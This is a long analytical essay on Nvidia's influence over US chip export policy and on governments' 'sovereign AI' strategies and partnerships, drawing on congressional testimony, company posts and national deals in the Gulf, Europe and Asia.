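Federal investigators are looking into whether Megaspeed, a company that rents out computing power, diverted Nvidia chips to China. The Justice Department has subpoenaed Nvidia as a witness, according to *Nvidia's Tim Teter faces Congress as DOJ subpoenas Nvidia as a witness* (Stanciuc, 2026). Huang says he did not believe Megaspeed was diverting chips.

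Accounts differ on when Nvidia cut off Megaspeed. The Commerce and Justice departments date Nvidia's decision to June 2025, the month American and Singaporean officials inspected Megaspeed. *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* (Mollman, 2026) reports that Huang accepted that date before the Senate and explained that Megaspeed had seemed unwilling to let Nvidia inspect some machines in its data centres. Under oath, Teter said he could not recall a block in June but remembered ordering one in October, after an Nvidia team failed to complete a check at a site in Malaysia.

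Huang and Teter also differ on when Huang found out. Huang told the House committees that he "didn't know until later, quite a bit later, in fact", while Teter testified that he had told Huang "right away", as Inquisitr's *Nvidia general counsel says he told Jensen Huang 'right away'* (2026) reports. Nvidia did not tell the US government that it had blocked Megaspeed, and did not automatically tell all the server makers that might have kept supplying it.

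The allegation most relevant to the question of influence is that Nvidia used its access on a customer's behalf. The two House chairmen say the company approached the US government after the former Megaspeed executive asked for information about Singapore's investigation. Lawmakers asked Teter whether Huang had wanted this done as a favour to her. He replied that one "must consider the possibility", according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Top Five Takeaways From NVIDIA General Counsel Tim Teter's Transcribed Interview* (2026). His reply is not an admission, and nothing made public so far shows that the approach changed what any official did.

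Nvidia defends its compliance by saying that it has a global export-control team and is strengthening it. In his Senate statement, Huang listed a new chief compliance officer, a new vice president of global intelligence, a board committee on national security and exports, and Fleet Intelligence, software that helps show where chips are. About two days before the first hearing, Nvidia also said it would require smaller cloud companies outside the United States to use the software.

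Lawmakers were unimpressed by how Nvidia had handled export compliance until then. Huang had told the House that Teter was mainly in charge of it, but Teter said that no single executive was, and that sales, finance, legal and shipping shared the job. Mast concluded that Nvidia "probably had controls like a video game chip-making company" (*Nvidia lawyer's comments show no one oversaw export controls, US lawmakers say*, 2026). Nvidia has enrolled over 100,000 chips in its Fleet Intelligence software, a small number for a company that shipped the equivalent of almost 3 million H100s in one quarter. Teter added that the software was not well suited to the generation of chips that includes the H200, which Nvidia had just negotiated to sell to China.

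These gaps matter for judging Nvidia's advice as well as its compliance. Warren asked whether Nvidia's licence applications had fairly described the risk that the Chinese military would get the chips. Huang replied that the company had argued the military was unlikely to depend on American technology. That may be true, but Teter testified that Nvidia had limited knowledge of how Chinese customers used its products. Officials who accepted the argument were therefore relying on a seller that could not have known whether it was right.

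Most of the government's account is still missing. The notice for the Senate hearing, *Protecting America's AI Advantage*, listed only Huang as a witness, so nobody from the Commerce Department was there to answer Warren's question about why the government had let him. Mollman and Feldman report that the committee has authorised a subpoena for Lutnick if he does not appear on 17 December. The House chairmen, who released Teter's 183-page transcript on 7 December, want to investigate further.

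### Belief and money as explanations

Trump's officials believed from the start that the world should build its AI on American chips, and this belief explains the end of the Diffusion rule better than lobbying does. The belief alone can't explain the H20 decisions, because the same officials held it when they restricted the chip in April and when they released it in July. Something else must have changed in between. The belief is also hard to separate from Nvidia's influence as a rival explanation, because Nvidia had been promoting it for years. Some officials surely reached it by themselves, but others may have first heard the argument in Huang's version, and documents are unlikely to show which officials did.

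Records could in principle settle whether officials' own finances influenced the rules. Warren told the Senate hearing that Huang's "friends in the Trump administration" stood to make a lot of money, according to Hendrix's transcript, and ABC News has reported that Trump owned Nvidia stock. If the president's shares had driven policy, one would expect it to have grown steadily friendlier to Nvidia, but his administration restricted the H20, refused Blackwell and imposed a charge that Huang called unworkable. This doesn't rule out a financial motive, because shares bought after the H20 ban could not have influenced it, and officials may have interests besides stock. Comparing officials' disclosures and trades with the dates of each decision would be a better test than pointing to their holdings.

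The government's official stake is better documented. By asking for 15% and then 25% of the proceeds, the administration gave itself a financial reason to approve sales that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) was supposed to judge on security grounds. Nvidia resisted the higher charge, but the arrangement helped the company in one respect, because the Treasury would for the first time lose revenue whenever BIS refused to license a sale of these chips.

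The table grades each decision by how strongly the evidence ties it to chipmakers' lobbying. "Strong" means someone involved has described the company's part in the decision in some detail. "Moderate" means the company asked for the outcome, had access to officials and got what it wanted, but another explanation could account for much of the result. "Weak" means the decision would probably have been the same without the company. Where a chipmaker lost, the grade is "none", although lobbying may have affected details that nobody has reported.

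| Decision | Result for Nvidia | Main rival explanation, or reason for the loss | Tie to lobbying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion rule published, January 2025 | Loss | Biden administration overrode the industry | None |
| H20 restricted, April 2025 | Loss | Fear of Chinese supercomputers | None |
| Diffusion rule withdrawn, May 2025 | Win | New president; objections from allies and other companies | Weak |
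| H20 allowed again, July–August 2025 | Win, with a 15% share it never paid | Rare-earth deal | Moderate for the permission, strong for the percentage |
| Cut-down Blackwell refused, autumn 2025 | Loss | Advisers united against it | None |
| GAIN AI Act left out of the defence bill, December 2025 | Win | White House wanted to keep its discretion | Moderate to strong |
| H200 allowed, December 2025 | Win | Revenue for the Treasury; relations with Xi | Moderate to strong |
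| 25% charge on the H200, December 2025–January 2026 | Loss | Trump wanted more money | None |
| H200 licence terms, 2026 | Mixed | BIS asked for the help and made the final decision | Strong for taking part, unknown for the final wording |
| Chip measures in the fiscal 2027 defence bill, pending on 4 December 2026 | Loss so far | Support from both parties, then the November scandal | None |

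## How "sovereign AI" spread through summits and industry forums

Nvidia argues in Washington over which countries it may sell to, but it also has to persuade other governments to buy. Since late 2023 it has done this mostly by promoting "sovereign AI". ICTworks, a website on technology and international development, summarizes the critics' view in the heading "The vendor wrote the policy". If the critics are right, the record should show that governments took up the idea after Nvidia began promoting it, and that their strategies resemble Nvidia's texts more than their own earlier strategies.

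### Sovereignty before AI

The idea behind "sovereign AI" is older than Nvidia's interest in it. Yew and colleagues trace "internet sovereignty" to a 2010 white paper in which the Chinese government claimed authority over the internet inside China's borders. Indigenous nations in Canada had been asserting rights to own and control data about themselves since 1998. France and Germany started the Gaia-X cloud project in 2019 because they wanted European companies to depend less on American providers.

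Yew and colleagues sort such claims by four meanings of sovereignty: control over what crosses a border, effective authority at home, freedom from outside interference, and recognition by other states. A supplier can provide one of these while advertising all four. For example, a data centre in Lyon keeps French data in France, but if the United States can block the sale of replacement chips, France is still exposed to outside interference.

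The British government used the word "sovereign" about AI before Huang's campaign began. In April 2023 it gave £100 million to a taskforce on foundation models, the large models behind systems like ChatGPT, and said the money would build "sovereign" national capabilities. A month earlier, a review it had commissioned recommended about 3,000 high-end accelerator chips for AI researchers.

### From Paris to Dubai

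On 17 November 2023, Huang appeared by video at ai-PULSE, an AI conference in Paris. Nvidia's blog quoted him as seeing "a recognition that every region and every country needs to build their sovereign AI". Nvidia was presenting sovereign AI to governments as a national need, and within days its executives were also describing it to investors as a market. VentureBeat reports that they described a "multi-billion dollar opportunity" over the next few years, and that Huang spoke of countries that couldn't afford to export their knowledge and culture "for somebody else to then resell AI back to them".

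The phrase reached a much bigger official audience on 12 February 2024 at the World Governments Summit in Dubai, an annual conference run by the United Arab Emirates. Huang said there that every country needed its own AI infrastructure and that "you cannot allow that to be done by other people" (BusinessLIVE, 2024). His interviewer, the UAE's AI minister Omar Al Olama, replied that his government completely subscribed to that vision. Caulfield reported in *NVIDIA CEO*, a post on the company's blog, that the summit had more than 4,000 delegates from 150 countries and that Huang had met leaders in Canada, France, India, Japan, Malaysia, Singapore and Vietnam in the previous six months.

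Critics often quote Huang as saying in Dubai that "every country needs sovereign AI". Those words come from the headline of Caulfield's post, which doesn't quote Huang saying them. He had said nearly the same thing in Paris, so the quotation hardly misrepresents his views, but its origin in a headline suggests that Nvidia's communications staff did much to spread the phrase.

Lee then defined sovereign AI in another Nvidia post, *What Is Sovereign AI?*, as a nation's capabilities to produce AI "using its own infrastructure, data, workforce and business networks". DFRLab's *The sovereignty trap* (2024) dates the definition to 28 February. The list doesn't include designing or making chips, so a country can meet the definition while importing every accelerator it uses. This suits Nvidia well because it sells accelerators.

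Meinhardt and colleagues call Huang and Nvidia "a primary driver and beneficiary" of the term "sovereign AI", and Yew and colleagues cite earlier work that found Nvidia was among its first and main promoters. Neither group credits Nvidia with inventing the underlying idea. Nvidia seems to have added a short name, a definition that its products could satisfy, and a chief executive willing to repeat both in one capital after another.

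Nvidia has since removed the word "sovereign" from some of its texts. By August 2026 the headline of the Dubai post was "Every Country Needs AI", and "AI adapted for each country" had replaced Caulfield's "sovereign AI". The company gave no reason, and it was still using "sovereign" freely in a post about Britain that June. Anyone who now searches Nvidia's blog for "sovereign AI" will miss one of the texts that made the phrase famous.

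### Who convenes, who pays and who attends

A speech at a summit gives a supplier things a lobbyist has to work for, even though it isn't a request to a ministry. The supplier gets an audience of officials, a minister on the same stage, and press coverage that presents it as an expert on national strategy. The officials usually get an investment to announce.

Scaleway, a French cloud company that belongs to the telecom group iliad, organised the Paris conference, and iliad's deputy chief executive interviewed Huang. Scaleway rents out computing on 1,016 of Nvidia's H100 chips. Its *NVIDIA's presence at ai-PULSE* thanked Nvidia for supplying "countless H100s" and announced it as a founding partner of the next year's conference. Scaleway's *The Best quotes from ai-PULSE 2023* says the audience included politicians. They heard Nvidia say that France needed its own AI infrastructure, at an event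 run by a Nvidia customer that sells such infrastructure. Both companies may have been right, but nobody on stage had a reason to ask how much infrastructure France needed.

The host in Dubai was a government with its own stake in national AI. Al Olama said the UAE was already "moving aggressively" on language models and computing power. A state that wants to be known as a technology hub benefits when Nvidia's chief executive praises national AI at its summit. The invitation is therefore evidence that the UAE and Nvidia agreed, but only weak evidence that either persuaded the other.

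### The UK Sovereign AI Industry Forum

Nvidia went further in Britain by setting up a standing body, the UK Sovereign AI Industry Forum. NVIDIA's *‘AI Maker, Not an AI Taker’* announced the forum at London Tech Week in June 2025, with Nvidia and "some of Britain's best companies" as conveners and hosts. It named six founding members: the defence companies Babcock and BAE Systems, the banks Barclays and Standard Chartered, the telecom company BT, and National Grid, which runs the electricity network.

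Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, welcomed "NVIDIA setting up" the forum. Huang appeared beside the prime minister, Keir Starmer, and said Britain's AI industry was ready for take-off but was "just missing one thing", by which he meant infrastructure, according to TechInformed. On the same day the consultancy Public First released an analysis, which Nvidia quoted, estimating that a modest increase in AI data centres could add nearly £5 billion to national output, and that doubling access could add £36.5 billion a year. It argued partly that regions with more data centres grow faster. But companies also build data centres where the economy is already growing, so that pattern can't show how much growth a new one would bring.

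The government launched its own AI Opportunity Forum in January 2024 to encourage companies to adopt AI, with the technology secretary as a co-chair. *Government launches new AI Opportunity Forum* (2024), published by the trade association techUK, gives the full list of appointees. They included the heads of Microsoft and Google in Britain, but ministers chose the members and the subject. Nvidia's forum is different because the supplier and its partners host it.

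It is hard to find out what the forum has done. Nvidia's *How the UK Is Turning Sovereign AI Ambition Into Action*, published a year later, has two sentences about it. Nvidia wrote that dozens of participants from government, industry and start-ups had joined, and that the forum was "turning policy into deployment roadmaps", but it named no roadmap, meeting or official. The company also counted seven charter members, one more than it had named at the launch. The government's lists of ministers' meetings might record a minister's visit to the forum, but they would not record the advice civil servants heard there.

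In January 2025, five months before the forum's launch, the UK government's response to the *AI Opportunities Action Plan* promised to expand "sovereign compute capacity by at least 20x by 2030", so Britain clearly didn't get the idea from the forum. Nvidia also picked up a slogan from the government. At the launch, it attributed the ambition to be "an AI maker, not an AI taker" to Starmer. A year later, it wrote that Huang and Starmer had declared it together.

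Later British policy only partly matches Nvidia's interests. SC Media UK's *Breaking Down The UK Government’s AI Sovereignty Plan* describes a £1.1 billion plan from 2026, with £750 million for a national supercomputer and for domestic chip capabilities. The supercomputer would benefit whichever companies supply it. But Nvidia had little reason to ask for British chips, and the government's science advisers had already recommended a "sovereign" chip design industry in July 2025, in the Council for Science and Technology's *Building a sovereign AI chip design industry in the UK*. The forum may have influenced the size or specification of something in the plan, but outsiders can't tell without seeing its papers.

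British companies have also used the phrase for their own purposes. *'Resilience or reliance'* (Koopman, 2026) reported that in September 2026 executives from BT and other companies signed an open letter asking for more than £20 billion of spending on sovereign AI. BT is a founding member of Nvidia's forum, and Cosine, the British AI lab that coordinated the letter, belongs to Nvidia's programme for start-ups. But the signatories also wanted critical infrastructure not to rely on a single "tech stack", meaning one supplier's combination of hardware and software. This suggests they were not only repeating Nvidia's message. Cosine and BT would themselves gain from the £20 billion.

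### Nvidia's conferences

Nvidia also runs its own events, including GTC, which began as a conference for programmers. Its main session in California now includes a Sovereign AI Summit on how nations are adopting AI factories. At the Paris edition in June 2025, Huang said that "every country, every society" would use what he called intelligence infrastructure (Caulfield, in *NVIDIA CEO Drops the Blueprint for Europe’s AI Boom*). CTV News reported that his pitch was gaining ground on that tour of London, Paris and Berlin because European leaders had grown wary of depending on a few American technology companies and had drawn President Trump's anger.

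In October 2025 Nvidia held its GTC conference in Washington, where Huang announced supercomputers for the Department of Energy and ended by thanking the audience for "making America great again". Abroad, Nvidia promoted national independence, which is compatible with this message of American leadership only if a country can be independent while still relying on American chips.

Nvidia held the 2026 European edition of its GTC conference in Berlin. Two days before Huang's speech, Euronews' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang warns Germany is falling behind in AI race* (2026) reported his warning. *Nvidia CEO encourages Europe's lagging AI sector* (McHugh, 2026) reported that about 3,000 developers, analysts and journalists were in the hall, where Huang presented a data centre that arrives in a container and takes days to set up. McHugh put Europe's share of the world's AI computing capacity at 5%, against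 75% for the United States. The gap is real and troubles European developers as well as Nvidia, but a government that judges its position in AI by its share of computing capacity can improve that position only by getting more capacity. By the time of the conference, the German government had chosen Nvidia as its American partner for industrial AI, according to ComputerBase's *Nvidia GTC Berlin 2026*.

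The meaning of sovereignty has also broadened as Nvidia's business has grown. In September 2026 the company agreed to buy Hugging Face, a platform for open models, for $12.93 billion. In London the next month, Huang told British agencies and companies not to rely on closed models from OpenAI and Anthropic for critical work, partly for "sovereignty reasons", as Ingham (2026) reported in *Nvidia's Jensen Huang warns UK against relying on 'opaque' AI models*. The argument has merit, since a ministry can run an open model on its own machines and inspect it, but those machines will probably contain Nvidia's chips. Huang also told reporters that he had met the new prime minister, Andy Burnham, over whisky and told him that economic growth was "literally sitting right in front of you". Nvidia hardly needs a forum to reach the government when Huang has such access, but the forum also brings in customers.

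Smaller events follow the same pattern. A deputy director of Vietnam's National Innovation Center spoke at an Nvidia "AI Day" in Ho Chi Minh City in September 2025. In the full title of a post that month, *Canada Goes All In on AI*, Nvidia described itself as joining technology leaders in Montreal "to Shape Sovereign AI Strategy". Canada had published its Sovereign AI Compute Strategy nine months earlier. The title is good evidence that Nvidia wanted to influence strategy, but poor evidence that it succeeded.

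### Seats on advisory bodies

Chipmakers also advise governments through official committees. In February 2023, before Huang's Paris remark, the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, published *A Blueprint for Building National Compute Capacity for Artificial Intelligence*, a guide for ministries planning their computing power. Keith Strier, then the Nvidia vice president responsible for work with governments, chaired the expert group behind it. The OECD advised governments to plan for capacity, effectiveness and resilience, and it listed sovereignty under resilience.

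This comes closer to a vendor writing policy than anything Huang said in Dubai, because it produced a planning guide that officials could follow step by step. The advice was also given openly. The OECD named Strier and his employer, other experts sat in the group, and OECD staff prepared the text. Still, someone from a hospital system or a consumer group might have started with what a country needs AI for rather than how much computing power it has.

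Strier also joined the US National AI Advisory Committee in 2022. In 2024 Huang and AMD's Lisa Su joined a Homeland Security board on the safety of AI in critical infrastructure, and the Trump administration ended the board the following January. Huang now sits on the president's science and technology advisory council. These appointments are public and are evidence of access, but a committee's published recommendations rarely show which member proposed what.

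### National strategies beside vendor texts

If governments copied from Nvidia, their strategies should show it. The table lists four strategies alongside the vendor contacts that preceded them.

| Country | Strategy | Sovereignty wording | Main measure | Earlier vendor link |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| India | IndiaAI Mission, March 2024 | "Tech sovereignty" | 10,000 or more GPUs | Prime minister met Huang, September 2023 |
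| Canada | Sovereign AI Compute Strategy, December 2024 | In the title | C$2 billion | Letter of intent with Nvidia, February 2024 |
| United Kingdom | AI Opportunities Action Plan and response, January 2025 | "Sovereign compute capacity" | At least 20 times the capacity by 2030 | National supercomputer built on Nvidia chips |
| South Korea | National computing plan, February 2025 | Later, a contest to build the country's own models | 10,000 GPUs within the year | Naver, a Korean internet company, promoted sovereign AI |

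Canada fits the critics' account best. Its strategy uses Nvidia's phrase, followed Huang's visit and a signed letter, and focuses mainly on computing power. But Canada had a national AI strategy as early as 2017, and its researchers had complained for years that they lacked computing power.

India and South Korea state their targets in GPUs, as a supplier would. The number of GPUs is an awkward measure for a government because chips differ greatly in speed and an idle chip counts as much as a busy one. But it is easy to announce, and the British review of March 2023 had counted accelerators before Nvidia's campaign. Expert groups working for India's technology ministry had recommended a public network of GPUs by October 2023, a month after Narendra Modi met Huang and a month before the Paris speech. That timing is consistent both with Nvidia having influenced the recommendation and with the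 groups having reached it independently.

In South Korea, Naver, a domestic company, arguably did more than any other vendor to spread the idea of sovereign AI. It built a large Korean-language model and argued that countries needed their own models. In June 2025, its head of AI research became the president's senior adviser on AI. The appointment was a more direct route into government than any summit, and it led to a policy of funding Korean models.

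The most distinctive shared term is "AI factory", which is also the best candidate for an uncredited borrowing. Nvidia had been calling data centres "AI factories" since 2022. In January 2024 the European Commission gave the name "AI Factories" to its programme for opening public supercomputers to start-ups, and it later planned "gigafactories" with around 100,000 advanced chips each. The Commission's announcement didn't credit Nvidia with the term. The Commission could have come up with the name independently, since "factory" is a common metaphor and its programme includes training and support as well as machines.

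Nvidia's later texts are of limited use for this comparison. NVIDIA's *How Nations Are Deploying AI for Strategic Priorities*, from July 2026, lists "five ingredients of a national AI strategy": a national imperative, a trained workforce, models and data, a local ecosystem, and AI factories. Strategies written in 2024 and 2025 can't have copied this list, though Nvidia's staff may have given the same advice in person earlier. Britain's Sovereign AI Fund also has five priorities, which a minister listed in the House of Lords, according to Westminster Brief's *Sovereign AI Fund*, but they have little else in common with Nvidia's five. They include health, scientific discovery and "compute efficiency", which means getting more out of fewer chips.

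This evidence gives modest support to the complaint that governments use chipmakers' ideas without credit. India, Canada and the Commission didn't attribute their wording to a vendor, but governments seldom do, and in most cases their own earlier texts are as plausible a source as Nvidia's. They also haven't hidden their contact with Nvidia, since ministers stood next to Huang and thanked him. A ministry's drafts and the submissions it received before writing them would be far better evidence than the finished strategy, but few ministries publish both.

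### Sovereignty on the seller's terms

Yew and colleagues studied how companies talk about sovereignty by reading the posts tagged "sovereign" on Nvidia's blog from 2019 to December 2025, along with material from cloud companies and developers of language models. They conclude that these companies turn a disputed political value into a product and so risk becoming the ones who define it. Questions that selling equipment can't answer, such as who decides what a country's electricity and data are for, tend to be left out.

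Yew and colleagues base their comparison between sovereign AI and Middle Eastern oil partly on how the companies described themselves. When Aramco was an American company, it described its business in Saudi Arabia as a partnership and hired historians and political scientists to tell a story of national modernisation. The story also helped the monarchy, which used it to strengthen its authority and territorial claims. Yew and colleagues see the same mutual benefit in sovereign AI, where a government can look ambitious while a supplier gets land, electricity and customers. They note that Nvidia lobbied the Japanese government to generate more electricity for AI.

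The comparison with oil companies is most useful for skills training. Oil companies trained local workers mainly to operate the companies' own machinery, so the producing countries still needed foreign experts after they nationalised the industry. Nvidia also trains officials and engineers, including more than 100,000 developers in India, often on its own tools. Its NeMo software for building models is open source, but using it in a finished product requires a licence that starts at $4,500 per GPU per year. Yew and colleagues therefore suggest that governments measure how much of the training would still be useful with another supplier's products, which a ministry could do before signing an agreement.

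They admit that the analogy has limits. The direction of trade is different, and so is the geography, since oil is found only in certain places while companies present AI as something any country can develop. A government today therefore has more choice than a king with one oilfield, though it may have less once its programmers have learned Nvidia's CUDA software. The evidence also comes mostly from what companies publish, so it shows how Nvidia would like governments to think about sovereignty, but not whether officials were convinced or simply found the language convenient.

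### Reasons governments had of their own

Governments had good reasons to want more control over AI, independent of Huang's trips abroad. One reason was language. Yew and colleagues report that OpenAI's GPT-4 described the ownership of Dokdo, islands that South Korea controls, as disputed between Korea and Japan, which encouraged Korean efforts to build national models. Singapore's SEA-LION models have outperformed leading companies' models on Indonesian languages.

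Security is another reason governments want sovereign computing. According to a House of Lords Library briefing, the French Senate asked Microsoft France's legal director under oath in June 2025 whether he could guarantee that French citizens' data would never go to the American authorities without French consent. He said no. His answer gave European governments a reason for sovereign computing that did not come from a chipmaker.

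They also feared losing access altogether. In an earlier essay, Yew and colleagues date the desire for self-sufficiency in AI to the American trade war with China in 2018, five years before the Paris speech. British MPs warned in 2026 that the country "may not be able to count on its allies" for critical technology. Meinhardt and colleagues report that American controls on Nvidia's chips seriously delayed Kazakhstan's first supercomputer.

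These motives explain why governments wanted sovereignty, but they are a weaker explanation of what governments bought. A national model can serve the Korean language, and a domestic data centre run by a domestic company can make it harder for foreign authorities to get at data. Neither protects a country against an American decision to stop selling it chips. A government that mainly feared such a decision would put money into chips from several suppliers, or into designing its own, as Britain has begun to do. Nvidia's influence is more plausible where a government expresses concern about foreign dependence in its strategy but then measures its progress by the number of GPUs it has from one American company.

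## Sovereign AI partnerships: what governments and chipmakers agree to

Many governments get their GPUs through a partnership rather than an ordinary purchase. A minister and a chief executive announce the partnership together, often promising a very large number of chips. It may take a year or more before outsiders can tell how many of those chips anyone has paid for.

### The usual form of a deal

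The first document is normally a memorandum of understanding, which sets out what the parties intend to do but usually doesn't bind them. It names a local partner, often a telecom operator, which already sells to ministries and has buildings with power, cooling and fibre-optic lines. Meinhardt and colleagues report that Nvidia works with the operator Ooredoo in Qatar. In Ecuador it works with Telconet, whose AI factory supports uses such as urban safety.

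The partner then orders the chips, usually inside complete servers. Nvidia also trains local engineers and supplies its own software, including NeMo for building models and Nemotron, a family of open models that a government can adapt to its language. A ministry that buys the whole package doesn't have to buy the chips, networking, cooling and software separately and make them work together. Some AI factories can be ready in 90 days.

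A deal can shrink at several points between the memorandum and a working computer. Some countries need an American export licence. Someone has to sign a binding order and finance it, the site needs electricity, and engineers have to install the chips. The first press release often gives the figure the parties hope to reach once all these steps are complete.

In June 2026, Meinhardt and colleagues at Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI) counted 25 countries with Nvidia AI factories, but their count doesn't separate these stages. They included a country only if Nvidia or an official partner had called a deployment there an "AI factory", regardless of the deployment's size. They relied mainly on company announcements, blogs and partners' statements, and checked press reports where necessary. The count is therefore good evidence of how widely Nvidia's product name is used, but not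 of how much computing power governments have.

### Saudi Arabia's Humain

Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman launched Humain, a state-backed AI company, on 12 May 2025, the day before President Trump arrived in Riyadh. During the visit, Nvidia and Humain announced plans for data centres of up to 500 megawatts over five years, with several hundred thousand GPUs, starting with 18,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips. (Companies often measure data centres by power capacity, which limits how many chips they can run.) AMD and Humain announced another 500 megawatts and up to $10 billion of investment. By November 2025, Humain was talking about using up to 600,000 Nvidia chips within three years, some of them in the United States.

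That November, the US government authorised Humain to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 GB300s, about 6% of the 600,000, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports*. Humain had to meet security and reporting requirements, which officials were still discussing with the company when they announced the approval.

Humain's next plan with Nvidia, announced in October 2026, was for up to 84 megawatts, or about 27,000 GPUs. EconoTimes' *HUMAIN Plans Up to 84 Megawatts of AI Capacity With NVIDIA* (2026) reports that the first GPUs were due by the end of the year and that the announcement gave no contract value. The National's *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan* (2026) adds that 50 of the 84 megawatts are for an unnamed American customer, which leaves about 11,000 GPUs for all other users. Arab News' *Nebius becomes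 Humain’s first customer for AI giga campus at Neom* (2026) reports that the first customer for Humain's campus at Neom, a development on the Red Sea coast, is also foreign, the Amsterdam-based cloud company Nebius. Exporting computing power may be a good business for a country with plenty of energy and land, but it adds less to Saudi Arabia's own AI capacity than the announced totals.

The government has started lending money to Humain. Nexithon Technologies' *Saudi Arabia Finances the Grid Before the GPUs* (2026) describes two loans from the state's National Infrastructure Fund, signed on 8 November 2026. One provides up to 1.1 billion riyals ($293 million) for GPUs that use about 25 megawatts. At the ratio of chips to power in the October plan, that is about 8,000 GPUs at $36,500 each. The other provides up to 1.4 billion riyals ($373 million) for substations and power lines that could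 serve a full gigawatt. In January, Humain and the fund had signed a non-binding framework for up to 4.5 billion riyals, and the two loans cover a little over half of that amount.

Humain and the developer DataVolt have begun building the first 100 megawatts of a planned 1.5-gigawatt campus at Oxagon, Neom's industrial area, according to MEED's *Humain and DataVolt start Oxagon data centre work* (2026). Evertiq's *AMD Instinct AI infrastructure goes live in Saudi Arabia* (2026) reported in September that AMD's MI355X accelerators were already serving customers. AMD, Cisco and Humain plan to add up to 250 megawatts from 2027 and to reach as much as 1 gigawatt by 2030.

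### The UAE campus

The same week, Trump and the UAE's president unveiled a much larger project in Abu Dhabi, a 5-gigawatt campus with a first phase of 1 gigawatt, under an agreement between the two governments (U.S. Department of Commerce, *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1*, 2025). G42, the UAE's state-backed AI company, leads the work. According to *Statement by Ambassador Yousef Al Otaiba on the U.S.-UAE AI Acceleration Partnership* (2025), its partners in the first phase, called Stargate UAE, are OpenAI, Oracle, Nvidia, Cisco and the Japanese investor SoftBank. The partners, which do not include AMD, planned to have 200 megawatts ready in 2026.

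The Times of Israel calculated that 200 megawatts would run about 100,000 chips, or about 1,400 GB300 servers with 72 chips each. The calculation is based on an estimate by the research firm TrendForce that each server uses about 140 kilowatts.

The UAE's access to chips depends on its pledge to invest $1.4 trillion in American energy and AI projects, Fortune (2025) reported. That is about 2.6 times the UAE's annual GDP. G42's chief executive promised that the company would match in the United States what it builds in the UAE, according to a statement republished by AI Spectrum India. Negotiations over these investments delayed the chips. Middle East AI News' *US approves billions in Nvidia UAE sales* reported that an approval came after months of talks and pressure from Nvidia, and a week after Huang had complained about the delay.

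In November 2025 the Commerce Department allowed G42 to buy up to the equivalent of 35,000 GB300s, the same as Humain and about a third of what the first 200 megawatts would need. American companies in the UAE could get their own licences, and Microsoft had already installed more than 21,000 Nvidia GPUs there under licences from the Biden administration. The 2025 agreement reportedly let the UAE import 500,000 advanced chips a year, of which only 20% would go to G42, according to Middle East AI News' *US to ease AI chip export rules for UAE*. Most of the rest would presumably go to American companies. As in Saudi Arabia, foreign firms would own or use much of the computing power in the country.

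The UAE's ambassador in Washington said on 8 May 2026 that the first Nvidia chips had arrived (The National's *UAE receives first shipment of Nvidia's advanced AI chips* (2026)). Two months later, the Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026) removed the licence requirement for the main buyers: the UAE government, a list of American companies and two Emirati ones. Freifeld (2026), in *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment*, identifies the two as G42 and its subsidiary Core42. They must "become U.S. companies" by 6 April 2027 or apply again to keep their status. This is a strange condition for a sovereign AI project, since the UAE's national champion gets the most secure access to chips by becoming an American company.

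In December 2026, *UAE–US AI Campus* (Nagraj, 2026) reported that G42 had completed two buildings for the first 200 megawatts. That matches the original plan, but not the 500 megawatts that the UAE Embassy's *The UAE-US AI & Advanced Tech Partnership* gives for 2026. A finished building may still lack some of its chips.

The rest of the campus may differ greatly from the original plan. In March, Iranian missiles and drones damaged two Amazon data centres in the UAE, and in April Iran's armed forces named Stargate as a target. *The UAE is splitting up its $30bn AI data centre* (Stan, 2026) cites a Reuters report, based on six unnamed sources, that planners have since been redrawing the 26-square-kilometre campus as a network of smaller sites, some of them underground. Reuters could not establish whether anyone had approved the new plan.

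### Germany's industrial cloud

Germany's deal is much smaller and further along. Nvidia announced an AI cloud for European manufacturers in June 2025. That November, Huang and Deutsche Telekom's chief executive, Tim Höttges, presented it in Berlin as a €1 billion partnership. Nvidia would supply up to 10,000 GPUs, Deutsche Telekom would run them in a Munich data centre, and the German software company SAP would provide business applications. The centre opened in February 2026 with nearly all the promised chips.

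Deutsche Telekom is the buyer and hopes to sell computing time to companies that design products, simulate factories or train robots. The government is involved less directly. The German state owns about 28% of Deutsche Telekom, partly through its development bank. The economics ministry also funds one of the centre's first announced customers, SOOFI, a project to build an open European language model.

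Meinhardt and colleagues describe the cloud as a way for Europeans to rely less on Google, Microsoft and Amazon. It does that by putting a German company in charge of the machines, but they are still Nvidia's. The cloud is also tiny compared with the companies it is meant to replace. The order for Amazon's cloud division that Nvidia announced in August 2026 was 200 times as large as the cloud.

AMD has no part in the Munich centre, but the University of Stuttgart chose its accelerators for Herder, a public research supercomputer planned for 2027. JUPITER, Germany's biggest public supercomputer, has about 24,000 Nvidia chips.

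### South Korea's chip order

On 31 October 2025, during the Asia-Pacific summit in Gyeongju, Nvidia announced that South Korea would get more than 260,000 of its GPUs. The government, Samsung, SK Group and Hyundai were each to receive up to 50,000, and Naver was to receive 60,000. Korean newspapers estimated the chips' value at up to 14 trillion won, or about $10 billion. More than four-fifths of the chips were for private companies, some of which would probably have bought them anyway, although news reports often called this South Korea's order.

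The government had also planned at least 28,000 of its 50,000 chips before Huang arrived. In August 2025 the science ministry chose the cloud businesses of Naver, NHN and Kakao to buy and run about 13,000 Nvidia GPUs, using 1.46 trillion won from a supplementary budget. These appear to be the same 13,000 that Nvidia described in October as the first phase. The draft budget for 2026, also from August, had money for 15,000 more. Huang could offer the government a place in the queue, which is useful when a supplier is sold out.

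Nvidia also needs South Korean companies. SK Hynix and Samsung make most of the world's high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that sits beside the processor in an accelerator. Few other governments that buy from Nvidia have a domestic company that Nvidia would struggle to replace.

### Britain's announcements and its own computers

In September 2025, during Trump's state visit, Nvidia said that it and its partners would invest up to £11 billion in Britain and install as many as 120,000 GPUs by the end of 2026. Cloud companies such as Nscale and CoreWeave were to buy the GPUs. The British and US governments signed the Technology Prosperity Deal, a non-binding memorandum, the same week, but the US suspended it in December over other trade disputes.

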